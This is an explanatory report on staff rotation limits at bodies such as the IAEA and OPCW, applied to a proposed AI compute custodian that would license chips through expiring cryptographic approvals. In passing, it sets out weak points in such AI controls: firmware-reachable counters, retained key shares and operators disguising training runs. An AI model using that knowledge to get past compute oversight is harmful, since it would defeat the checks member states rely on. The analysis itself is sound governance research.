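# Staff rotation limits and the recruitment of scarce technical experts in international secretariats, with application to an AI compute custodian

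## The staff an AI compute custodian would need

An international organization has delegates, who represent the member states and vote, and a secretariat, the standing staff who do its work. The secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear sites, and that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons. Member states have attached rules to these jobs that would be unusual in private companies. Some bodies make professional staff leave for good after a set number of years, a practice called rotation. Many spread posts among nationalities, and many pay on scales that the United Nations sets. All three rules shrink the pool of people a secretariat can hire or keep. This hardly matters when the post is for an accountant, but it can determine whether the body is able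 to do its job when the post needs a specialist of whom the world has only a few hundred.

The same rules would apply to an AI compute custodian, a body whose approval would be technically necessary for certain large AI computing facilities to run, or to be used for certain purposes. The custodian would verify requests, grant or withhold cryptographic approval, inspect sites and look after secure hardware. No such body exists as of December 2026, but researchers have described the technical mechanisms in some detail, and these determine what kinds of staff it would need.

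### From request to approval

The central device is a licence that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as cryptographic keys that work like temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the lock into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each control a simple operation the chip needs, and stop performing it unless an authorization had recently arrived. The default has to be "off" because a stop signal might not reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that each circuit would need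 fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

To renew its licence, the chip generates a random number that it will never use again, and the operator sends that number to the licensing authority. The authority signs it with a private key and returns the signature. The chip checks the signature using a public key in its read-only memory. If the signature is valid, the chip adds to an allowance that each computation reduces. An old licence can't be reused because each renewal requires a signature on a new number.

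Whoever holds the private key therefore decides whether the chips run, and no government would want a single person to hold it. Cryptographers can split the key into shares so that producing a valid signature takes, say, any five of nine people. Each of the nine is a key-holder, and five is the quorum.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computation in AI training) on 1,000 H100 chips, which takes about six days at half the chips' peak speed. The company files its code, data and estimate of the computation. Evaluators at the custodian read the code and judge whether the company estimated the computation honestly and whether the model is likely to have dangerous abilities. An inspector at the data centre confirms that the chips are the ones on the register and that nobody has opened their enclosures. A manager weighs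 the two reports and recommends approval. Five key-holders check the recommendation against the original request and sign. Their signatures unlock 10²³ operations, a little more than a day's work, so the custodian has to renew its approval four times for the run to finish. If monitoring on the fourth day shows a different program running on the chips, the key-holders withhold the last licence and the run stops within about a day. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the same approach, in which the authority grants a time-limited licence to a developer who has passed an audit and revokes it by declining to renew it.

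The choice of quorum affects how much vacancies matter. With a quorum of *k* out of *n* key-holders, an outsider must win over *k* of them to get an improper approval, but need only remove or persuade *n* − *k* + 1 to paralyse the body. With a quorum of five out of nine, both numbers are five. Raising the quorum to seven makes bribery harder, but three absences would then stop every facility that depends on the custodian. An unfilled post counts as an absence. In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular posts at Professional level and above were vacant, partly because tight budgets had delayed recruitment, according to the agency's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). At that rate, a panel of nine would usually be one or two people short.

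### What each role demands

Key-holders need to know enough cryptography to understand exactly what they are signing and to notice when someone has altered a request on its way to them, but they don't need to be able to train a model. Above all, they need to be hard to bribe or intimidate, which no examination tests for.

Hardware-security engineers protect the signing machines and the locks on the chips from attackers who may include intelligence services. Ansari compares three designs. Locks scattered across a chip provide redundancy but are physically exposed. A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but one successful attack on it defeats all the protection. Using counters already in the chips is the cheapest option, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined adversary, because chipmakers built the counters for debugging and anyone with access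 to the firmware can reach them. An engineer at the custodian would have to know each design's weaknesses, and people with that knowledge mostly work for chip companies or governments.

Machine-learning evaluators have to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. Software can help. Ansari reports classifiers that recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Detecting disguised work takes someone who knows how people train frontier models now, and that knowledge quickly goes out of date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an evaluator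 who had been away from the field for three years would overestimate the computation needed by a factor of 27.

The custodian would need inspectors to visit data centres. Ansari argues that the realistic aim for governance hardware is to make tampering evident, as the IAEA does, because making it impossible is out of reach, and evidence is worth little unless someone trustworthy examines it. Inspectors need to understand data-centre wiring, power and cooling, and to know the limits of each measurement. For example, they cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power draw alone. They also see commercial and military secrets, so they must be discreet.

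Managers would assemble the findings, recommend decisions and answer to member states. They would need to know enough about every specialism to overrule a specialist when necessary, and they would face most of the political pressure.

### What the published proposals provide for

Several proposals would give an international body powers of this kind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and would require several parties to sign cryptographically before a frontier training run could start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have an outside authority, possibly an international one, approve or deny licence renewals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves open whether one government or several parties would issue the licences. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty approval and treats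 the choice of signatories as an open question.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went further and drafted a treaty article by article. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires prior approval for those above 10²² FLOP. A Coalition Technical Body administers the treaty through seven divisions, ranging from chip tracking to legal compliance. An Executive Council sits above that body. Its first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions.

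The workload would require a large inspectorate. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility under continuous verification. Governments would update their registers of such clusters at least every 90 days, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer of AI chips in advance. Inspectors could make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours of the Council's call.

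The draft has few provisions on the people who would do the work. The Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and the Council can recall the holder at any time. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the training thresholds alone for up to thirty days, which makes the post an obvious target for anyone who wants influence over the system. Each party sends a representative to the division that polices research. The inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection must both accept the inspection team. Council members provide the funding through assessed contributions. The articles set no length of service for anyone below the Director-General, no pay scale and no rule on the balance of nationalities. An appendix urges governments to invest in recruiting talent for AI monitoring but does not discuss how an international employer would attract it.

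One clause does settle a staffing question. It requires training runs in the monitored band to have written approval from inspectors who represent the United States and China and are physically at the site, which leaves the decision to national officials. This makes sense between two rivals who distrust each other, because each can watch the other and neither has to trust an international staff to be neutral. It offers much less to the other members, who would have no protection against a bargain between the two. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative much closer to a custodian, in which all new AI chips would carry locks and need approval from several parties to keep operating, but they leave it out of the treaty text.

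Political efforts have so far stopped well short of creating a compute custodian. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for global standards before the UN Security Council (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that week, asked for a mechanism to align national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for coordination from leaders at the UN but wanted practical solutions. On November 30 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still offering "a starting point" for shared standards. An authority that controlled the chips would be a much larger step than these proposals for rules.

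The hardware isn't ready either. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A custodian that opened sooner would have to rely on inspectors at first, then add key-holders and hardware engineers as the locks came into use. Its staff terms of service would have to remain workable as the mix of staff changed.

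### The international civil servant

If the custodian is to serve all its members, its staff need a different legal position from that of the national inspectors in the draft treaty. International civil servants keep their nationality but answer only to their organization. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and forbids member states to try to influence them. The CTBTO, the Vienna body that prepares the verification of the nuclear test ban, holds its staff to similar rules in the Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service, a code that many organizations share. The CTBTO is also a useful comparison because its secretariat has about 300 people from more than 90 countries, many of them in technical jobs such as seismologist, radionuclide expert or software developer.

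Organizations mainly use two kinds of contract. A fixed-term contract ends on a stated date unless the organization renews it, while a permanent contract runs until retirement unless the organization has specific grounds to end it. Staff who need a renewal have a reason to please whoever decides on it, which can make them less independent. The IAEA classes people on fixed-term contracts of at least a year as regular staff, and a rotation policy limits how long most of them can stay.

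Internationally recruited specialists hold Professional grades, which run from P-1 to P-5, below directors at D-1 and D-2. Support staff are usually hired locally and belong to a separate General Service category. The UN normally requires at least two years of relevant experience at P-2, five at P-3, seven at P-4 and ten at P-5, so grade depends more on years of experience than on how scarce a person's skills are. A researcher who had led a frontier training run at 28 would probably enter around P-3 and earn a fraction of what an AI company pays.

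The legal formula for choosing among candidates hardly varies between organizations. Article 101 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) reproduces, makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration and calls for due regard to the importance of recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The IAEA's Statute replaces "competence" with "technical competence" and adds due regard to what each member contributes to the agency. It also explicitly makes geography and contributions "subject to" the paramount consideration. Legally, a weaker candidate should therefore never win a post on nationality alone.

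### Expert, independent and from many countries

The formula works only if there are enough able and honest candidates for an organization to consider nationality as well. That condition is harder to meet in frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and suggest that the group critical to frontier development numbers in the hundreds. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large amount of computing power.

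They arrived at 2,708 by adding up the contributors named in the technical papers and announcements of six developers. Three of the developers are American, with about 80% of the names, and the other three are Chinese. The contributors hold a wider range of passports, but their careers, shares and professional friendships are tied to a handful of firms in two countries. The custodian would judge requests from those firms, and the governments of those two countries would have the most to gain from controlling it.

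The three requirements conflict. The most expert evaluators are likely to come from the companies under inspection. Excluding them will produce candidates who are more independent but know less about current methods. Spreading posts widely among nationalities will rule out many of the remaining experts, although it also makes the staff harder for any one government to control. The custodian could ease the conflict for key-holders, who need integrity and moderate technical knowledge and could come from almost anywhere. The conflict would remain for evaluators and hardware-security engineers, because the same few people would have to meet all three requirements.

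## How limits on length of service work at the IAEA and similar bodies

In most UN organizations, staff "rotation" means moving to another post or duty station within the same organization, but at the IAEA it means leaving the agency. Zhang and Inomata (2012) pointed out this difference in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, written for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body. The IAEA also moves staff internally, and made 52 "career development reassignments" among its Professional staff between June 2023 and June 2025. Under the agency's staff rule, a reassignment does not extend how long someone may serve.

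Rotation is also separate from a term limit for the head of an agency. The OPCW's Director-General serves four years and can serve one more term, according to the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025). That limit applies to one person whom member states choose politically, and it does not affect how long inspectors stay. An organization can have one limit without the other. The IAEA was already limiting its specialists' service in 1993, but in 2012 Zhang and Inomata were still recommending that it limit its Director General to two successive terms.

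Cryptographers use the word in a third sense, with "key rotation" meaning the replacement of a key with a new one, on a schedule or after a suspected leak. The person who holds the key may stay the same. In a compute custodian, staff departures would force a change of this kind, because each departing key-holder's share of the signing key would have to stop working. The remaining key-holders could do this without touching the chips, by generating a fresh set of shares in the same private key. The public key in the chips' memory would stay valid, and an old share would not combine with the new ones. But if a quorum of former key-holders had secretly kept their shares from the same old set, they could still sign together.

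### Seven years at the IAEA, and the way around them

The IAEA's limit on length of service comes from Article VII of its Statute, which requires that the agency's permanent staff be "kept to a minimum". A staff regulation qualifies this as the minimum "compatible with the efficient operation of the Agency". The Statute does not mention rotation or set a number of years. The IAEA chose to comply by putting its Professional staff on fixed-term contracts and limiting how long it would keep renewing them, though it could have employed a small career staff and hired consultants for everything else.

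A notice to all staff dated 25 May 1993 set a timetable for this. Its text survives in *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021), which compares the limits at the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) with those at five other bodies. A newcomer received a three-year contract, which the IAEA could extend by two years if it still needed the person and was satisfied with their work. Five years was the normal tour of service, and staff were to presume that they would then leave. The IAEA could add one or two final years for programme reasons, so seven years was the maximum for anyone who did not obtain a long-term contract.

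The 1993 notice allowed staff to apply for other vacancies at the agency, and those who moved to an unrelated job in a different division started a new tour of service from zero. A versatile official could in principle have spent a whole career there in successive seven-year tours. The Staff Rule that IRENA quoted in 2021 closes this gap by counting all continuous employment, whatever the division or function. It leaves two smaller gaps, because it excludes years in the General Service category and restarts the count after a break of more than a year. Someone who spends fourteen months at a national laboratory can therefore return for another full tour.

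Suppose an enrichment specialist joins in January 2027 at the age of 40. The first contract runs to the end of 2029, with the first year as probation, and a two-year extension completes the normal tour at the end of 2031. The specialist may have to leave then. The Director General may instead grant up to two more years, after which the specialist would normally leave, by the end of December 2033. The other option is a long-term appointment, which lasts five years and can be extended repeatedly until retirement. If the Director General grants one between the fifth and the seventh year, and it is extended until the retirement age of 65, the specialist would stay until about 2052, around two decades longer than without it.

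In form, the long-term appointment is still a fixed-term contract, so the IAEA can grant hundreds of them and have hardly any permanent staff on paper. The rule allows one where the agency needs the same person to carry on essential work, or where it has "other compelling reasons" of its own. A proposal has to address three points:

- whether the specific function needs continuity
- whether the person's conduct and performance are of the highest excellence
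- whether their technical expertise will stay useful for as long as they are likely to serve

To apply the last of these, a manager has to predict how valuable a technical skill will be perhaps twenty years ahead. The others are easier to judge, but "compelling reasons" could cover almost any capable person in almost any post.

According to Zhang and Inomata, the Joint Advisory Panel on Professional Staff meets twice a year to discuss the cases and make recommendations to the Director General, who decides. In 2012 each meeting led to about 20 to 25 approvals. No written policy capped the number of long-term appointments, but successive Directors General had kept to an informal guideline of no more than 40% of staff.

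So much discretion caused resentment. Most of the staff who answered the inspectors' survey opposed the rotation policy or wanted it reformed, though only 37% of those surveyed replied. Most of the officials and member-state representatives the inspectors interviewed wanted to keep the policy, but with clearer criteria and a fairer process. The inspectors recommended more transparency in how the agency grants long-term appointments but did not challenge the policy itself.

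The agency now gives applicants a simpler version. The IAEA's *Professional staff*, an undated recruitment page, describes a first appointment of typically three years and a maximum tour of service that "shall normally be seven years". *Director (SGIS)(D1)*, a June 2026 vacancy notice for a post running the safeguards department's computer systems, has the same wording and applies it to all Professional and higher posts. Neither text mentions the five-year norm of 1993 or the long-term appointments that the word "normally" leaves room for, so an applicant who relied on these texts would not learn how many staff stay until they retire.

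### How many people the limit removes

A seven-year limit with no exceptions would require about one-seventh of the staff, or 14%, to leave each year. In 2003, the OPCW's member states adopted that figure as the average turnover they wanted. The IAEA's turnover from rotation was much lower. Zhang and Inomata reported that 9% of its fixed-term Professional staff left for any reason in 2011, including 5.1% who retired, 2.1% whose contracts expired and 1.5% who resigned.

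The inspectors concluded that rotation had removed less than 3.6% of staff, or fewer than 34 people. This figure is an upper bound because it includes resignations as well as expired contracts, and some of those who resigned would have left anyway, for family reasons or a better job. Others may well have resigned because they were approaching the limit, so counting only the expired contracts, about 20 people, would probably give too low a figure.

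The number was low because 39.5% of Professional staff held long-term appointments in October 2011, just under the informal ceiling. A month later, the share was 54% among the 419 Professional staff in the Department of Safeguards, which inspects nuclear sites. It was 29% in the Department of Management and the Director General's offices, and 18% in the four departments for nuclear energy, nuclear sciences, safety and technical cooperation. Safeguards, the department whose work most resembles a compute custodian's, had fewer than half of the agency's Professional staff but nearly two-thirds of its long-term appointments.

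Recruitment and departure figures give a rough idea of a newcomer's chance of staying. The IAEA filled 73 Professional posts in 2006, and those recruits were reaching the end of the normal tour in 2011. Two panel meetings a year produced 40 to 50 long-term appointments. If these were all first-time grants, well over half of an intake of that size was staying on. The remaining 20 to 30 people roughly match the number whose contracts expired. About as many people retired each year as received long-term appointments, so the Director General would mostly have been replacing retiring long-term staff with new ones. That would explain how the long-term share could stay between 35% and 40% for years.

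The most recent figures are harder to interpret. On 1 June 2025 the IAEA had 1,136 regular Professional staff and expected 360 of them to leave within seven years, 277 because they would reach retirement age and 83 because they were already on a final fixed-term contract. The limit therefore appears to apply to only 7% of the staff, and more than three people would retire for each one who leaves because of it.

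That reading is wrong because the forecast leaves out staff who are not yet on their final contract. An official who joined in 2024 is on a first contract and so is not among the 83. Yet under a seven-year limit, that official has to leave by 2031 unless the Director General grants an exception. Everyone on the staff in June 2025 without a long-term appointment will reach the limit by June 2032, when the forecast ends. The 776 people not forecast to leave are either long-term staff some way from retirement or newer staff whose future the agency hasn't yet decided.

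These numbers give only a range for how many people face the limit. The minimum is 83 and the maximum is 859, which is everybody except those due to retire. If the guideline of 40% still holds, about 680 people have no long-term appointment, eight times the number on final contracts. The 277 retirements don't settle how many people face the limit, since a person who joins at 60 will retire within the period without ever needing an exception.

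The same problem makes comparison with the past unreliable. In 2011 the secretariat forecast that 550 of its 950 regular Professional staff (58%) would leave within seven years. The equivalent share in 2025 was 32%. The agency may now grant long-term appointments much more freely, or the earlier forecast may have counted everyone who could reach the limit on length of service. A count of long-term appointments in 2025, like the one for 2011, would show which explanation is right.

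The 83 final contracts are not enough to conclude that rotation at the IAEA has become a formality, since actual departures, if anything, suggest the opposite. In the two years to June 2025, 249 regular Professional staff left, or about 125 a year. If about 40 a year retired, the average in the agency's forecast for the next seven years, then about 85 a year left for other reasons. That is about 7% of the staff, twice the upper bound for 2011. The IAEA did not break the departures down by cause, so resignations and transfers to other organizations could account for much of the increase.

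### Comparable rules elsewhere

Zhang and Inomata contrasted the IAEA with the OPCW, the CTBTO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states based in Vienna. They wrote that staff under the limit at these three bodies must leave "without exception". The written rules of the CTBTO and the OPCW contradict this. The CTBTO can keep someone past seven years to retain "essential expertise or memory". The OPCW's Staff Regulations let the Director-General exempt linguists and locally recruited support staff (OPCW, 2018), and the organization later allowed a few extensions beyond seven years (OPCW, 2023) and a few rehirings (OPCW, 2025). Of the three, only the OSCE has regulations that provide no way to exceed its limit on total service.

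| Organization | Maximum service | Exempt groups | Exceptions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Normally 7 years | General Service staff | Long-term appointments, renewable until retirement; return after a break of more than a year | IRENA, 2021; IAEA, 2026 |
| OPCW | 7 years | Linguists and local General Service staff, if the Director-General decides | One-year extensions, three at most, for up to 10 posts at a time; one rehiring for another 7 years, for up to 20 posts at a time | OPCW, 2018; OPCW, 2023; OPCW, 2025 |
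| CTBTO | 7 years | General Service staff | Extension to keep essential expertise or memory, after a panel review; return after a break of more than a year | IRENA, 2021 |
| OSCE | 10 years in total; 7 in one post below P-5, 5 at P-5, 4 for directors and heads of mission | General Service staff and short-term appointments | None beyond 10 years | IRENA, 2021 |
| OECD | 5 years on fixed-term contracts, for grades up to A5 | Senior grades A6 and A7 | One more year to complete a conversion, or up to three in limited cases; conversion to an open-ended contract | IRENA, 2021 |
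| IRENA | Normally 7 years | None in 2021 | One extension of up to 2 years; up to 4 more for staff serving in January 2017 | IRENA, 2021 |

The OECD, the Paris organization that does economic research and sets standards for mostly rich countries, has the shortest limit, at five years, but probably also the weakest. It works like a long trial period. After five years of satisfactory service, an official can move to an open-ended contract if managers judge that the person has potential, can adapt to other subjects and fits the skills the organization expects to need. Officials who do not get an open-ended contract leave. The OECD can still end an open-ended contract if, for example, the work changes and the official lacks the new skills. But unlike the IAEA's long-term appointment, the contract has no end date, and the holder does not have to ask for another extension every five years.

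When a manager at the CTBTO wants to keep someone past seven years, a panel assesses that person alongside other candidates before it makes a recommendation to the Executive Secretary, who heads the organization. The IAEA's rule does not require this comparison. To stay, the official must be better than the available replacements, not just useful. The organization also learns whether the expertise really is scarce. But outsiders may not bother to apply for a post whose holder wants to stay.

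The OECD exempts its two senior grades from its limit on length of service, while the OSCE is stricter with senior staff than with others. OSCE directors and heads of mission may stay four years in a post, and ordinary professionals may stay seven. The OSCE's rule suits an organization that worries about powerful officials staying too long. An organization that mainly wants fresh technical knowledge has less reason to adopt it, because directors seldom do the technical work.

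Most of the limits also apply to continuous service rather than to a lifetime total. The IAEA and the CTBTO will rehire people after little more than a year away. The OPCW normally requires three years and allows only one return. A short required break hardly interrupts a career, but it does send the official to another employer, and the choice of employer matters when the official needs to be independent.

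IRENA had the strictest rule on support staff because its limit also covered the General Service category. Its management calculated in 2021 that all 151 staff would have to leave within ten years. The Director-General proposed to exempt support staff and to let professionals convert to open-ended contracts after five years, in wording taken almost directly from the OECD's regulations. If the member states had agreed to the whole proposal, the seven-year limit would have formally remained, but staff could have made their careers at IRENA.

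### Challenges before the tribunals

International organizations are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so an official who objects to a limit has to go to an administrative tribunal. For the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, this is the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. The tribunal dismissed a complaint about the IAEA's tenure policy in Judgment 2702, according to a table of cases in *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session* (Fauth, 2011). The *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review* lists the same outcome for Judgment 2660, on the OPCW's tenure policy. Either complaint may have failed on narrower grounds, such as a missed deadline, so the dismissals don't prove that the tribunal endorsed the policies. But other judgments summarized by Fauth, a lawyer in Washington, make it fairly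 clear why directly challenging a limit would be difficult.

One obstacle for an official who challenges non-renewal is that the tribunal treats the decision as discretionary and will overturn it only for specific faults, such as a breach of procedure, a mistake of fact or law, or an abuse of authority. The rules of the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO weaken the official's case further by providing that a fixed-term contract carries no expectation of renewal. An official who accepted a post on those terms has little ground to complain when it ends.

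Staff already in their posts when a limit was introduced might argue that they had an acquired right to the old terms. The tribunal recognizes such rights only for fundamental terms of employment, the kind that lead someone to take a job or stay in it. It considers the nature of the term, the reason for changing it and the effect on the official, and the test is hard to meet. When the International Olive Oil Council lowered its retirement age from 65 to 60, four officials claimed a right to work until 65. The tribunal rejected their claim, partly because the age had been 60 when they joined. It also thought the increase to 65 in 2001 was unlikely to have persuaded them to stay, which Fauth called "a dubious conclusion".

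The four officials still won. The Council's rules required it to consult two staff committees before changing the regulations. It had failed to consult one and had never asked the other for an opinion on a specific text, so the tribunal set the decision aside. Staff could challenge a new length-of-service limit on the same grounds wherever the rules give them a right to be consulted.

Officials also win when an organization breaks its promises or uses the end of a contract for an improper purpose. The International Criminal Court told a spokesperson that he would have "the next months" to improve his work, then gave notice about six weeks later that it would not extend his contract. The tribunal found an abuse of authority and awarded him 7,500 euros for the lost chance of an extension, plus 2,000 euros in moral damages. The CTBTO declined to renew the contract of a radionuclide officer who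 had suffered harassment. The tribunal concluded that the organization did so to get rid of a personal and professional conflict that it had taken no steps to resolve. It awarded her 15,000 euros in moral damages, on top of compensation worth two years' pay and benefits that the CTBTO had already accepted it owed her.

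## Does rotation protect against capture and entrenchment?

Administrative tribunals decide whether an organization broke its own rules when it let someone go. They have no reason to ask whether limiting length of service makes staff more trustworthy, which a compute custodian would need to know before adopting a limit. A limit that helps against one kind of failure by officials may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Supporters often focus on one kind, arguing that nobody should hold a sensitive post long enough for outsiders to win them over.

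### Four dangers for a custodian

Capture by the official's own government is the oldest worry. For example, an evaluator on leave from a national laboratory might read a foreign company's request that describes an unpublished training method. If a former colleague at the ministry asks for a summary, the evaluator may send one because they expect to return to the laboratory in two years.

Another government has no career to offer, so it has to work in secret. Its intelligence service learns that one of the custodian's hardware-security engineers is deep in debt and pays it off in return for the layout of the signing machines. After that, the threat of exposure is enough to keep the engineer cooperating.

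A company under inspection may capture an evaluator without making an offer. For example, an evaluator in the last year of a contract might doubt the company's estimate of the computation for a planned run but let it pass because the company is hiring people who understand the custodian's procedures.

Entrenchment can happen without outside influence. For example, one engineer might have run every replacement of key shares since the custodian opened and written the only complete instructions. If a new manager proposed a different procedure and the engineer called it unsafe, nobody else would know enough to disagree. Even an honest engineer would then hold a veto that the member states never granted.

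### What the IAEA expects to gain

Most of the benefits that the IAEA's secretariat has claimed for its rotation policy concern expertise and staffing, not capture or entrenchment. According to Zhang and Inomata, rotation brings in people with recent experience of laboratories and nuclear installations, which keeps the staff as well qualified as their national counterparts. Those who leave take their training home to national institutions. The agency can also adjust its staff more easily when its programme changes, appoint more women, younger people and nationals of underrepresented states, and deal with poor performers.

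Bribery, improper ties and independence don't appear on the list. A few of the benefits would help indirectly, since letting an entrenched official's contract run out is easier than proving misconduct. But the expectation that staff will take their skills home assumes that many have a national institution to return to, which the UN's founders saw as a threat to independence. The inspectors also list two drawbacks that bear on capture. Staff who know they will leave may feel less loyalty to the agency, and they may struggle to find another job.

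### Whether ties need time, and whether leaving breaks them

The case for rotation as a safeguard rests on three premises: improper ties take time to form, departure breaks them, and a successor finds what the predecessor hid. If all three hold, a rotation limit reduces both the number of captured staff and the harm each can do.

Length of service matters for entrenchment, because the engineer in the example became indispensable by doing the same job for years. It matters less for ties that people bring with them. A custodian's evaluators would arrive with friends at the companies they had just left, and perhaps shares in them, and an intelligence service could recruit an engineer before the engineer applied.

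A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the share of recruits who arrive already captured, *h* the yearly risk that an honest official succumbs, and *T* the number of years that everyone serves. If nobody recovers, and the staff include equal numbers at every stage of service, the captured share at any time is:

1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*)

If *p* is 5% and *h* is 1%, both of which are guesses, about 8% of the staff are captured at any time under a seven-year limit, compared with about 16% under 25-year careers. The quorum magnifies the difference. If each of nine key-holders is captured independently of the others, and all the captured ones serve the same outsider, the chance that this outsider controls five of them is about 1 in 2,800 with the limit and 1 in 140 without it.

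That is a large benefit, but it depends on the limit leaving *p* and *h* unchanged. Short service may put off people who want a career, and governments may fill the gap with their own officials. If this raises the captured share of recruits, *p*, from 5% to 13%, the benefit disappears. It also disappears if the need to find another job raises the yearly risk, *h*, from 1% to about 3.6%. Much of the dispute over rotation is about whether a limit has side effects that large.

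Rotating staff out breaks some ties better than others. An official who served a home government's interests goes back to that government. An official who did a company a favour may collect the reward after leaving. A foreign agent loses access to the building but still knows how the signing machines work, which the custodian may keep using for years.

Rotation should help most against entrenchment, provided the organization doesn't exempt the person it most needs to replace. The only engineer who knows how to replace key shares would easily qualify for one of the IAEA's long-term appointments. Managers are also most tempted to keep people when they have failed to train a replacement, so a custodian that copied the IAEA's criteria might exempt its entrenched staff and rotate everyone else.

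### What successors notice

New staff can only uncover a problem if they recognize it as one, and the history of the IAEA's inspections suggests they may not. Until 1991 its inspectors checked only the nuclear material that states had declared, although the states had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme then exposed the gap.

Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, traces the habit to negotiations in 1970, which according to the department's first head left inspectors with a near-taboo on looking for hidden facilities. Later recruits assumed that declared material was their whole job. Some newcomers noticed, but it took a scandal from outside to change the practice. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who joined in 1985, was surprised that even the legal office shared the assumption. Roger Howsley, a British nuclear specialist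 who attended a meeting of the agency's safeguards advisers, asked his boss why anyone would divert material they had declared, and his boss replied that he would eventually understand.

Everyone shared this mistaken method, and a successor might well do better at spotting one person's secret favours. But Findlay does not treat turnover as a cure. He recommends that the agency study how rotation affects its inspectors' attitudes and learn how other organizations build a loyal, permanent inspectorate.

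A custodian's evaluators would also leave a successor less to check than an accountant does. A nuclear inspector can often return to the material and measure it again. But if an evaluator wrongly accepts a company's estimate, the run will be over and the model will exist by the time a successor reviews the case. To catch the error, the successor needs the original code, the monitoring records and time to go through old cases. Unless someone is assigned to reopen a sample of past approvals, newcomers will spend their time on new requests instead.

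Reopening cases doesn't require anybody to leave for good. Banks often make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks away each year, so that a colleague does their work and may notice something odd. A custodian could do this with its evaluators and with the engineer who replaces the key shares. It would then check for hidden problems every year, rather than only once, when a seven-year limit forces someone out.

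### What the bribery experiments tested

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in areas prone to corruption. There was no good evidence that this worked, because nobody can measure bribery reliably before and after a reform, and governments usually act after a scandal, when officials are already being careful. Abbink therefore tested the idea with a game at the University of Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999).

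Half of the players played firms and half played officials, though the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer an official between 1 and 9 more. If the official accepted, the computer tripled the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of the two 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other players in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out of the game.

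In an earlier experiment with 36 players, each firm dealt with the same official throughout. Abbink ran the game with 54 new players, most of them students, and randomly re-paired them every round.

| | Same pairs throughout | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of decisions manipulated | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per player and round (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

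In Abbink's experiment, rotation reduced bribes by 44% and manipulated decisions by two-thirds, because neither firms nor officials could expect future business with each other. Manipulated decisions fell partly because officials were less likely to return the favour even after receiving an offer. Firms that did not know whom they were dealing with still offered a bribe in about a third of rounds, although purely self-interested players would never have done so. Abbink also pointed to bribery outside the laboratory that did not depend on repeated dealings, in which cities had bribed Olympic officials over a single choice of venue.

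Later experiments have mostly supported Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours, which should make a long relationship unnecessary. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries more often kept a bribe without returning the favour when it came from a stranger. The German players acting as firms expected this and offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes.

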